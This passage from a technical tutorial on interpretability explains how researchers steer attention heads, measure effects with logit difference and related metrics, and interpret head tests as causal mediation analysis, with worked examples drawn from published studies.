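Here $\mu$ is the head's average output on training examples, and $v$ is the difference between its average outputs for two opposite answers, such as "left" and "right", scaled to unit length. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which measures how far the current output is from $\mu$ along $v$. The edit multiplies that deviation by $1 + \alpha$ and leaves everything else in $h$ unchanged.

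Suppose a head is 0.2 above its average along $v$ on an image where the correct answer is "left", and 0.2 below on one where it is "right". Adding a fixed shift of 0.5 gives 0.7 and 0.3, which pushes both images towards "left". Projective steering with $\alpha = 2.75$ gives 0.75 and −0.75, which pushes each image further towards its correct answer. Projective steering changes almost nothing when the head is close to its average, and it strengthens the mistake when the head is on the wrong side of its average.

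Because $v$ appears twice in the formula, replacing it with $-v$ has no effect. An experimenter has to set $\alpha$ below −1 to reverse the head's signal. At exactly −1, the edit is a mean ablation along $v$ alone.

Stöhr and colleagues applied the rule to three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They selected heads by patching and steered one in Gemma3-4B, seven in Ministral3-3B and twelve in InternVL3.5-4B. They tried 33 strengths from 0 to 8 on half of the data and chose 2.75, which gave the largest average gain there. On the other half, average accuracy also rose in all three models. Unlike a constant vector, this edit uses information that the head extracted from the image, so the result is more informative about the head's role.

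### Changing where a head attends

Adding a vector to $h$ changes what a head writes but leaves its attention weights alone. Adding the same vector $s$ to the head's value vectors at all positions has an equivalent effect. The attention weights sum to one, so

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(W_V x_j + s) = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j + s$$

and $s$ passes through unchanged wherever the head attends. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses this argument to explain how some steering vectors can act without changing attention.

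Other methods change where the head attends by altering the attention scores, from which softmax computes the weights. Adding a vector $r$ to the query changes the score for each key $k$ in proportion to $r \cdot k$, so the head attends more to positions whose keys point in the direction of $r$. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) analyses this as query-space steering. Another way is to add a number directly to the scores of chosen positions. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews methods of this kind that make a model attend more to its instructions, some by changing selected heads and others all of them.

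These edits test a different claim, that the answer depends on where a head reads from. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) showed models four images in a grid, forced chosen heads to attend to one of them, and compared the probability of the correct answer when the heads read from the right image and from a wrong one. Randomly chosen heads could also steer the answer, so the study always compares its scores with those of random heads.

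Steering a head towards one position also takes attention away from others. *Inherited Heads* (2026) steered heads in audio language models towards one segment of a recording. Of the attention that segment gained, 17% came from the other segments, 42% from the text of the prompt, and 41% from the attention sink, a position where heads put attention that isn't needed elsewhere. The edit therefore did much more than switch the heads from one speaker to another, and the study did not test how much of the steering effect came from suppressing the sink.

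### What steering can show that deletion cannot

Steering a head allows more specific predictions than ablating it. Experimenters usually predict that an ablation will lower performance, but many kinds of damage can do that. If a name mover in GPT-2 small carries the name "Mary", pushing its output towards its average output on "John" sentences should raise the logit of "John" relative to "Mary" and leave most other tokens' logits unchanged. Patching from a matched prompt can test a similar prediction, but it replaces the head's entire output. Steering changes the output along only one direction in its 64-dimensional space, by an amount the experimenter can vary.

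Steering a head in the opposite direction should have the opposite effect. *ChainSearch* (2026) ran this check on directions meant to improve a model's reasoning on a synthetic search task. With 512 test problems, neither sign consistently did better, and heads chosen because their outputs separated the two classes had no consistent advantage over random heads. Passing the test is weak evidence on its own, because the model's output is roughly linear for a small enough $\alpha$, so almost any direction will reverse its effect when the sign flips. The test is informative if the researcher predicted which sign would favour which answer, and if the effect is larger than that of a random direction.

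A graded response to $\alpha$ is further evidence, because if a direction carries a quantity the model uses, a larger push should have a larger effect until the model starts to break down. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found no such response for a probe concerned with the role of a model's written reasoning. The error rate stayed flat across all strengths over 4,356 generations, and random directions gave the same result. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths would also be weak evidence, since it could come from general disruption.

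Finally, a direction that represents a general property should work on prompts unlike those used to build it. The direction may instead encode the form of the answer. For example, if "acceptable" was always option A in the original prompts, the direction may just promote "A". *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests for this by changing which identifier stands for which meaning after building the direction. It also repeats its head-level edits with every sign reversed.

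### Function vectors

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an early case of transfer. It studies in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, a model given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" should answer "slow".

They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. Next they ran the model on prompts with the example answers shuffled, which hides the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The score for each head was the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer, averaged over tasks. This is denoising, with an average in place of the output on a single clean prompt. In GPT-J, they took the ten heads with the highest scores, out of 448, and added up those heads' average outputs for a task to make its function vector:

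$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{k \in \text{top 10}} \bar{a}_k$$

where $\bar{a}_k$ is the average contribution of head $k$ to the residual stream. Unlike the directions above, this is a sum of averages with nothing subtracted.

The experimenters then gave GPT-J a single word with no examples and added the vector to the residual stream at layer 9. Accuracy across six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the entire residual stream instead gave only 9.5%, so the choice of heads mattered. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a vector built from 100 heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

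The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "The word 'x', means" with the opposite of x 55.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% without it. With the English-to-French vector, it continued "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

A function vector seems to do more than raise the logits of likely answers, such as capital cities. Todd and colleagues tested this by building substitute vectors that gave nearly the same token probabilities when decoded directly. For country capitals, the substitute scored 29.0% and the original 83.2%. Function vectors also had little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later computation has to act on them.

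Some vectors could be combined. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "capital of the first country in a list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The combined vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of that task. The same arithmetic worked only 6% of the time for translating the last word into French.

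The experiment shows that the heads' combined output is enough to trigger a task, but not what each head contributes. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) later found that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning from a few examples, especially in larger models. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training.

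### A full example: false beliefs in Qwen2.5-14B

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) combines patching, steering and transfer. It starts with the false-belief task, which psychologists use to test whether someone can reason about another person's beliefs. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves, and the owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The model is asked where Alice would go to find the truck, and it should answer "Elm Avenue". In a matched story, Alice watches the move, so the answer is "Juniper Lane".

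The same structure appears in tasks that involve no beliefs. A photograph taken before the move still shows the old location, while one taken afterwards shows the new one. In Python, after `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps the list's old contents when `a` changes, but after `b = a` it does not. Sahin and colleagues call a belief, photograph or variable "diverged" if it no longer matches the state of the world.

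They first patched each of the 1,920 heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one at a time, at the last token. To find heads that carry divergence, they paired prompts that had the same correct answer but differed in whether the belief had diverged. Patching a head between these prompts should move the model towards the other location if the head signals divergence, and have no effect if it carries only the answer. They also ranked heads on pairs that differed only in the answer. From the top 32 heads for divergence in the belief stories, they removed any that were among the top 22 for the answer, which left 22 heads in layers 28 to 36.

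For each of these heads and each task, they computed $d$, the average output on non-diverged prompts minus the average on diverged prompts. The edit to a head's output $h$ on prompt $p$ was

$$h(p) \leftarrow h(p) + \alpha\, s_p\, \lVert d^{T} \rVert \frac{d^{S}}{\lVert d^{S} \rVert}$$

The direction comes from a source task $S$ and the length from the target task $T$. The sign $s_p$ is +1 for a diverged prompt and −1 otherwise, so $\alpha = +1$ always pushes towards the opposite status. The experimenter therefore has to supply the prompt's true status, whereas projective steering uses the head's output.

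When source and target are the same task, $\alpha = +1$ moves a head's average output on one kind of prompt to its average on the other. This shift is small compared with one of 15 standard deviations. Setting $\alpha = -1$ moves the output the same distance in the opposite direction, away from the second average.

The measure was the margin $m$, the logit of the alternative answer minus the logit of the correct one. For comparison, the experimenters drew a random direction of the same length for every head and prompt. The reported effect is the average difference between the two:

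$$E = \frac{1}{n} \sum_p \left[ m_{\text{direction}}(p) - m_{\text{random}}(p) \right]$$

On 72 belief prompts, directions built from belief prompts shifted the margin by +20.9 logits, directions from photographs by +23.2, and directions from code by +15.6. A shift of 20.9 logits multiplies the odds of the alternative answer against the correct one by about a billion. With $\alpha = -1$, the effect reversed for all three sources, as predicted in advance, so the heads passed the sign test.

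Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the target task's own direction.

| Source of the direction | Belief prompts | Photograph prompts | Code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

All the transferred directions still had significantly larger effects than random ones. The results support a shared signal for divergence, but the low figures suggest that each task's direction is also partly specific to that task.

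The within-task directions have an unfair advantage, because Sahin and colleagues fitted and tested them on the same prompts. This overlap could inflate the +20.9 figure and the other 100% entries, which would make transfer look weaker than it is. It cannot explain why directions from photographs and code worked on belief prompts, although the length of those edits did come from the belief prompts. More seriously, a diverged belief or photograph in the stories always points to the location mentioned first, so part of the transfer between them could reflect a signal for "first location". In the code prompts, Sahin and colleagues could vary position separately from divergence, and the heads' outputs matched divergence much better than position.

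In another control, they kept the 22 directions and their lengths but shuffled them among the heads. The effect fell to within one logit of zero, so the directions work only in the heads they came from. This rules out a general effect of steering these heads strongly, but it adds little to the random-direction control, because each head has its own slice of the output projection and one head's direction has no particular meaning in another.

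Sahin and colleagues then examined how the signal affects the answer. They steered the residual stream after layer 41, just before 26 heads that retrieve the answer, and this time fitted the direction on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. Before steering, the retrieval heads put 11.5% of their attention on the old location and 3.5% on the current one in false-belief prompts. Subtracting the false-belief direction made them attend more to the current location. Restoring the heads' original queries while the steering stayed on undid 21% of the shift in the margin on false-belief prompts and 58% on true-belief prompts, where the researchers had added the direction. Restoring queries in random heads from the same layers undid 5% and 7% respectively, so the divergence signal acts partly by changing where later heads attend.

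The residual-stream experiment also measured the model's accuracy. Adding the direction on true-belief prompts shifted the margin by 5.4 logits and cut accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, while accuracy with a random direction was 85.8%. Subtracting it on false-belief prompts shifted the margin by 13.5 logits, but accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about the same as with a random direction.

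## Measuring the effect: logit difference and task success

In Sahin and colleagues' last experiment, the edit with the larger effect on the margin had the smaller effect on accuracy. How important a head appears can therefore depend on which measure is used.

### Log odds between two tokens

For the sentence about Mary and John, the logit difference is

$$\text{LD} = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$$

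Softmax divides $e^{z}$ for every token by the same sum, and this sum cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{Mary}}}{p_{\text{John}}} = \log \frac{e^{z_{\text{Mary}}}}{e^{z_{\text{John}}}} = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$$

The logit difference is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds of "Mary" against "John". *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports logit differences in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and notes that a difference of 2 nats makes the right answer about seven times as likely as the wrong one. GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 on the IOI task corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

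*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that a constant added to every logit cancels in the logit difference. The same constant would change each individual logit without changing the model's output.

### The recovery score

With a matched pair of prompts, the logit difference should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one, where "John" is the right answer. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the gap between these two values to measure how much signal there is to trace. The gap varies between prompts and models, so a change of one logit can be most of the gap in one case and a small fraction of it in another.

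Researchers therefore rescale the result so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. To do this, they subtract the corrupted value and divide by the gap:

$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If denoising a head raises the corrupted run's logit difference to −1.5, it recovers 1.5 of the 6 logits between the two runs, so the recovered share $R$ is 25%. A noising experiment starts from the clean run, where $R = 1$, and the share lost is $1 - R$. Faithfulness scores apply a similar ratio to whole circuits.

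The score is negative if a patch pushes the model further towards the wrong answer, and it can exceed 100%. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values from bar charts, does not clip its scores, so these cases stay in the results.

A small gap makes the score unstable. If one pair of prompts has a gap of 6 logits and a patch restores 3, while another has a gap of 0.1 and a patch adds 0.2, the scores are 50% and 200%. Their average is 125%, although the patches restored 3.2 of the 6.1 logits, or 52%. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small gaps, which left 229 of 256 pairs on one task. Dividing the average change by the average gap avoids the problem without discarding any pairs.

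### Why it suits a network that adds

Every head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so each also contributes to the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, which adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do.

A component's effect on a token's probability depends on what that probability was to begin with. Adding 2 to a token's logit while the others stay fixed raises its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% in one case, and from 30% to 76% in another. An experimenter who measured probability would conclude that the component mattered far more in the second case, although its output was the same. The logit difference between that token and any other changes by 2 in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the logit difference loses this advantage when a component's output itself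 depends on the output of earlier components.

The final layer normalisation complicates matters. It divides the vector at the last position by a scale $\rho$, which depends on the length of that same vector. Write $c_k$ for the output of component $k$, counting the initial token embedding as a component, and $w$ for the difference between the two unembedding vectors, with the normalisation's fixed weights included. Apart from constant terms,

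$$\text{LD} = \frac{1}{\rho} \sum_k w \cdot c_k$$

Gao and Gao computed this sum for Qwen3-4B, and it matched the model's margin with an average error of 0.045 nats. The formula therefore correctly divides the margin of a single run among the components, but it doesn't give the effect of removing one, because the removal also changes $\rho$.

For example, suppose the terms add up to 36, including 6 from one head, and $\rho$ is 12. The logit difference is 3, and the head's share is 0.5. Removing the head lowers the sum to 30. If $\rho$ also falls to 11, the logit difference becomes 2.73, a drop of 0.27, which is about half the 0.5 calculated from the formula.

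Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for the heads of GPT-2 small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They compared direct logit attribution, which holds $\rho$ fixed, with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted a head's output and recomputed $\rho$. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the real effect. It was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation. These figures are for one token's logit, and the error for a logit difference could be larger or smaller.

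Patching avoids this error because the model recomputes $\rho$ in the patched run. But a head that writes a long vector unrelated to either name can still increase $\rho$, which shrinks the logit difference towards zero but cannot by itself change the sign.

### Worked examples of what it misses

Suppose the logits at the end of the sentence are 15 for "Mary", 12 for "John" and 17 for "the". The model answers "the", even though the logit difference is +3 in favor of the correct name, "Mary". The table shows how four measures respond to changes in these logits, ignoring all other tokens.

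| Change | Logit difference | Log-probability of "Mary" | Probability of "Mary" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −2.13 | 12% | "the" |
| Both names up by 2 | 3 | −0.72 | 49% | "Mary" and "the" tie |
| "John" down by 5 | 8 | −2.13 | 12% | "the" |
| "the" down by 3 | 3 | −0.35 | 71% | "Mary" |

Raising the logits of both names by 2 leaves the logit difference unchanged but quadruples the probability of "Mary". This is useful for studying how the model chooses between the names, since the metric ignores heads that promote names in general, and Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly for this reason. But if the question is why the model completes the sentence correctly, the metric would miss an important head. In the third row, the logit difference rises by 5, but the model is no closer to answering "Mary".

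A different problem arises when the corrupted prompt mirrors the clean one, with logit differences of −3 and +3. A patch that wipes out the logits of both names leaves a difference of zero, and

$$R = \frac{0 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = 50\%$$

The patch has restored no information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so almost any damage to the model lowers that answer's probability and improves the logit difference. They advise checking the two answers separately.

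Checking the probability of "Mary" can also mislead, because lowering the logit for "John" frees probability for every other token, including "Mary". Comparing "Mary" with a name that appears in neither prompt helps. Another option is to use a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should then start near zero, so wiping out both logits would recover almost none of the difference seen on the clean prompt.

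When a task has several wrong answers, the logit difference needs a rule for combining their logits. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has ten possible answers, and it takes the logit of the original answer and subtracts the mean logit of the other nine. This difference can be positive even when another answer has a higher logit than the original. For example, if the original answer has a logit of 10, one other answer has 11 and the remaining eight have 2, the mean of the nine is 3 and the difference is +7.

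*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) instead sums the probabilities of the words on each side, such as "acceptable" and "yes" against "unacceptable" and "no", and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. This method gives about −1 for the ten answers above, because the largest rival dominates the sum.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tried several such measures on sets of animate and inanimate words. It chose the average logit difference over the full sets because this was stable across models, while differences in probability fell within a narrow range. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the correct option's logit with the mean of all four options' logits, so that the measure also captures components that help by lowering the logits of wrong options. It separately checks whether the correct option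 ranks first.

### Probability and log-probability

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda found that probability and logit difference can support different conclusions. They were re-examining the hypothesis that models recall a fact mainly at the last token of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, they restored MLP outputs at each position and added up the effects over all layers. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping a word, the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last subject token had a larger effect than the middle tokens by probability but a smaller one by logit difference.

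Measuring probability can also miss harmful heads. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 work against the correct name, so putting their clean outputs into a corrupted run should lower the name's probability. After a word swap, however, that probability averaged only 0.03, so it could fall by at most 0.03 on average. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, which did not reach the −0.027 cut-off for detecting a harmful head, although the logit difference detected it. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005. Probability then detected neither head, while the logit difference could still detect both.

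Log-probability has no such lower limit, and it depends on every competing token, including "the". But it barely changes once the model is confident. If "John" is the only competitor and the logit difference rises from 5 to 10, the log-probability of "Mary" rises only from −0.007 to −0.00005. Log-probability also doesn't distinguish a head that raises "Mary" from one that raises both names or lowers some unrelated word.

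Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole output distribution $P$ with the distribution $Q$ after the change:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P_t \log \frac{P_t}{Q_t}$$

KL divergence doesn't require choosing specific answers, so it is useful when the model rarely gets the answer right. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) used it because only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed the check that the model could answer correctly. But KL divergence counts any change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task. Removing a head gives a positive value whether the head was helpful or harmful.

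### Floors and ceilings in accuracy

Accuracy records only whether the answer is right, so it can hide small contributions. Suppose the logit difference is 5 and three heads contribute 2 each. Removing any one of them leaves a difference of 3, and removing any two leaves 1, so accuracy doesn't change. Removing all three leaves −1, and the model gets the answer wrong. An experimenter who removed the heads one after another and looked only at accuracy would credit the last head with the entire effect.

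The problem is worst when a model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Huang tested GPT-2 small on 200 additions of numbers up to 20, where it scored 0.0%, and on 200 examples of the word-copying task described earlier, where it scored 99.5%. On the additions, no ablation could lower accuracy further. On the copying task, a large effect would have shown up in accuracy, but ablating a head could considerably reduce the model's confidence without changing the top token.

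Log-probability had room to change on both tasks. The correct answers averaged −7.44 nats on the additions and −0.83 on copying. The copying average corresponds to a typical probability of about 44%, so the model was not close to certain even though its accuracy was near-perfect. On held-out copying examples, ablating the five top-ranked heads one at a time lowered the log-probability by 0.41 nats on average, which cuts the probability of the correct word by about a third. DistilGPT2 showed the same floor effect on additions, but its copying accuracy was 90.0%, so the ceiling effect was weaker.

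A graded measure such as log-probability still needs careful interpretation when the model almost never succeeds at the task. For example, a head that makes the model more likely to write numbers in general will raise the log-probability of the correct sum, even in a model that cannot add. I would treat such a result as evidence about the model's output, not about its ability to add.

Probability can also understate an effect when it starts near zero. In the moral judgments that *Rule vs. Consequence* examined, the model gave "Acceptable" a probability below 0.1 on 59% of items. On these items, the probability barely shifted, but the logit difference still shifted enough to measure.

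### When a shift changes the answer

A change in the logits changes the top token only if some competitor gains on it by more than the original gap. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states this condition for rounding errors, but it holds for any intervention. If $\delta_t$ is the change in the logit of token $t$, and $m$ is the token originally on top, the answer changes exactly when at least one other token $v$ satisfies

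$$\delta_v - \delta_m > z_m - z_v$$

The average shift in logit difference alone cannot predict how many answers change. An ablation that cuts the right answer's lead by 8 logits changes no answers if the lead was 10 on every prompt, but one that cuts it by only 1 changes every answer if the lead was 0.5. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, for example, Phi-4 wrote its signs with a median margin of 17.8 logits, and steering that overturned many sign errors in other models overturned almost none in Phi-4.

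*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) shows the same dependence on starting margins in models that answer questions about images. Adding irrelevant text to a question changed the margin from $m_0$ to roughly $a m_0 + b$. An answer that was originally "yes" survives only if

$$m_0 > -\frac{b}{a}$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = -1$, for example, an answer needs a starting margin above 1.25 to stay the same. Across models and benchmarks, the group of questions with the smallest starting margins had the highest rate of changed answers.

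Researchers have no standard for how large a shift in logit difference must be to count as a real change in behaviour. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) acknowledges this and counts a steered response as effective if the logit difference moves at least 0.2 in the intended direction. A shift of 0.2 multiplies the odds by only 1.22, so it can change which of two answers is more likely only if they were already almost equally likely.

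### Answers longer than one token

Many answers take more than one token. *Beyond Patching* scores only the first token of long country names. This works if the two answers begin with different tokens, but "South Korea" and "South Africa" may share a first token, and then the logit difference is zero whatever the head does.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* scores the whole answer instead. For an answer with tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_T$, the score is

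$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

The difference between the two answers' scores then replaces the logit difference in the recovery formula. Each token adds a negative term, so the sum tends to favour short answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses the average per token for its comparisons.

The experimenter computes these scores by feeding the model the answer's own earlier tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. The later terms therefore assume that the model would have written the earlier tokens correctly. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes next-token patching, which makes this assumption, from joint-token patching, which measures the effect on the whole sequence.

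The assumption matters more when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, since changing one word can change everything after it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) argues that patching from a single token can miss a head's role in this reasoning. The experimenters took each head's output at every token of the written reasoning and inserted it, one token at a time, after "The answer is" in a run without reasoning. Results for individual tokens were noisy, so the experimenters combined them by part of speech.

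*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) measures how far a patch lowers the probability of the original answer, for instance from 0.90 to 0.05, and also examines the text the model then generates. In Llama 3.1 8B, some patches led the model to write out a full chain of reasoning, and those taken from verbs succeeded more than 60% of the time. A next-token score alone would not show that the model had started to reason.

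Steering studies face the same issue when they make claims about free text. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) argued that multiple-choice scores and logit differences do not adequately measure open-ended behaviour. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer*, steered the residual streams of four models and scored most behaviours by the probability of one option relative to another, which depends only on their logit difference. When Raj tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and hallucination in free text, the gains carried over unevenly.

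Humans are slow at grading free text, and automatic graders need to be checked against them. A grade is also given only after the text is finished, so it doesn't show which head or token caused the difference.

### Whether steering moves the meaning or the letter

A direction that favours the right answer in a multiple-choice test may only favour that answer's letter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* examines this possibility. Its main dataset, NormBank, describes actions in social settings and labels each one "taboo", "normal" or "expected".

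The experimenters built their directions with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then changed which letter stood for which label, keeping the direction, layer and strength the same. For example, a direction might be meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected". With A now standing for expected and B for taboo, steering should favour A if the direction encodes the meaning, and C if it encodes the original letter.

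The table shows the average change in the margin between the target label and the label it replaces, in nats per token. Each value is averaged across four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random directions. The margin is based on the original letters in the second column and on the meanings in the third.

| Meanings of A, B, C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the meanings |
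|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the two explanations predict the same result, and the effect of 4.63 looks like successful control of the model's judgment. Under every reassignment, steering affected the letters more than the meanings. In two of the five reassignments, it moved the model away from the intended meaning.

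Since A was always in the first row, the direction might have been tracking the row instead of the letter. To check, the experimenters varied the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3, which gave 108 combinations. In all four models, the effect depended more on a label's place in its alphabet or number sequence than on its row. The effect was weaker with the new labels but did not disappear, so the direction was not entirely tied to the original letters. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception to the wider pattern in these tests, because the effect depended more on the meaning than on the letter.

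The results depended heavily on when the experimenters recorded the activations. Directions recorded just before the answer, after the model had processed the options, changed the probability margin for the original letters by 0.218. Directions recorded at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, changed it by 0.004. Recording earlier nearly removed the letter effect, but this did not prove that the earlier directions controlled the meaning.

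Most of these experiments steered the residual stream, but steering selected heads gave a similar result on NormBank. In the three models where head steering had worked with the original letters, its average effect was larger on the letters than on the meanings under all five reassignments. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labeled bad, ok or good, steering instead followed the meaning more than the letter under all five. The letter effect is therefore a risk to test for, since researchers can't assume it will occur.

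The study also compared multiple-choice scores with free-text responses, using published steering directions for two Llama 2 models. Three language models graded 918 responses, and their scores had a correlation of 0.93 with human scores on a sample of 180. Steering towards refusal greatly increased the multiple-choice score but did not detectably increase written refusals. Steering towards sycophancy lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but increased sycophancy in the written responses. Only steering towards hallucination produced an increase on both measures.

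### What to report together

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, which takes little extra compute because one run of the model produces every logit. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, for example, reports the logit difference, the share of trials in which the first token changes, and the percentage that a patch recovers.

It is useful to report at least the average logit difference in the clean, corrupted and changed runs when testing attention heads, along with each answer's logit and log-probability. A recovery percentage alone doesn't show how large the original gap was, or whether the correct answer's logit rose or the wrong answer's fell.

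Accuracy should be reported with the number of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, because ten new errors and ten corrections leave it unchanged. The distribution of logit margins before the intervention helps explain why those answers changed and others did not. If the claim is about letters or options, the experimenter should also reassign the letters to different options. For a claim about what the model writes, someone has to grade the writing.

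When these measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. That is reasonable when searching for heads that help the model choose between two names, where partial effects matter. Accuracy is a more direct test of whether the model needs a head to do the task, provided that the unaltered model's accuracy is at neither its minimum nor its maximum.

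## Head tests as causal mediation analysis

Patching compares two runs of a model. Noising and denoising the same head compare different pairs of runs, and their results can differ widely. Causal mediation analysis, which epidemiologists and statisticians developed to study people, defines what each comparison measures and how the results relate.

### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis divides a treatment's effect on an outcome according to whether it passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Judea Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may act on the disease or change how well the drug works. The total effect is the difference in recovery with and without the drug. The indirect effect is the part that comes from the extra aspirin, and the direct effect is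 the part that doesn't.

The direct and indirect effects can work against each other. In another of Pearl's examples, a contraceptive pill may cause blood clots, but it also lowers the risk of clots by preventing pregnancies, which make them more likely. Even if the total effect were near zero, the pill could still be unsafe for a woman who had no chance of becoming pregnant.

To measure a direct effect, the researcher changes the treatment and holds the mediator fixed. Suppose the treatment is a drug and the mediator is the amount of aspirin a patient takes. Pearl distinguishes the controlled direct effect, where every patient takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin, from the natural direct effect, where each patient takes whatever they would have taken without the drug. Consider a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin.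 The natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, but the controlled direct effect is positive if the prescribed dose is high enough.

An indirect effect is harder to isolate because no variable can be held fixed to block the direct route. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had been given the drug. For the patient above, the indirect effect is also zero, since aspirin alone does nothing. Both effects are zero even though the patient recovers with the drug and not without it.

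### Why a network is easier to study than a patient

Nobody can know for certain how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken on the drug, because the same patient can't be both treated and untreated. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that randomly assigning the drug is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. If the drug and the mediator interact, even a trial that randomises both cannot separate the two effects. Robins and Greenland also showed that the most common method, statistically adjusting for the mediator, can be biased, for example by an unmeasured confounder. Sicker patients might take more aspirin and also recover less often, which would make aspirin look harmful.

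The same concepts apply to a test of an attention head:

| Mediation analysis | Drug study | Head test |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One patient | One pair of matched prompts |
| Treatment | Drug or no drug | Clean or corrupted prompt |
| Mediator | Aspirin intake | The head's output |
| Outcome | Recovery | Logit difference |

An experimenter can run the same network on the same prompt repeatedly, changing one value each time. The head's output on the other prompt is in the cache, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate it. Hidden differences between units can't distort the comparison, because both runs use the same weights and prompt. The experimenter still has to average over a set of prompts, and the average may not hold for other kinds of prompts.

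In mediation analysis, unlike in direct logit attribution, the "direct" effect is everything that bypasses the chosen head, including effects that pass only through other heads. If head 8.6 changes the answer by redirecting a name mover, that change is part of 8.6's indirect effect, even though 8.6 writes nothing useful to the logits itself. The name mover's indirect effect includes much of the same change, so the heads' indirect effects need not add up to the total effect.

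### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this method to language models. They studied how GPT-2 associates occupations with gender. After "The nurse said that", the small model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the odds of "he" against "she" were 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the odds rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the odds:

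$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

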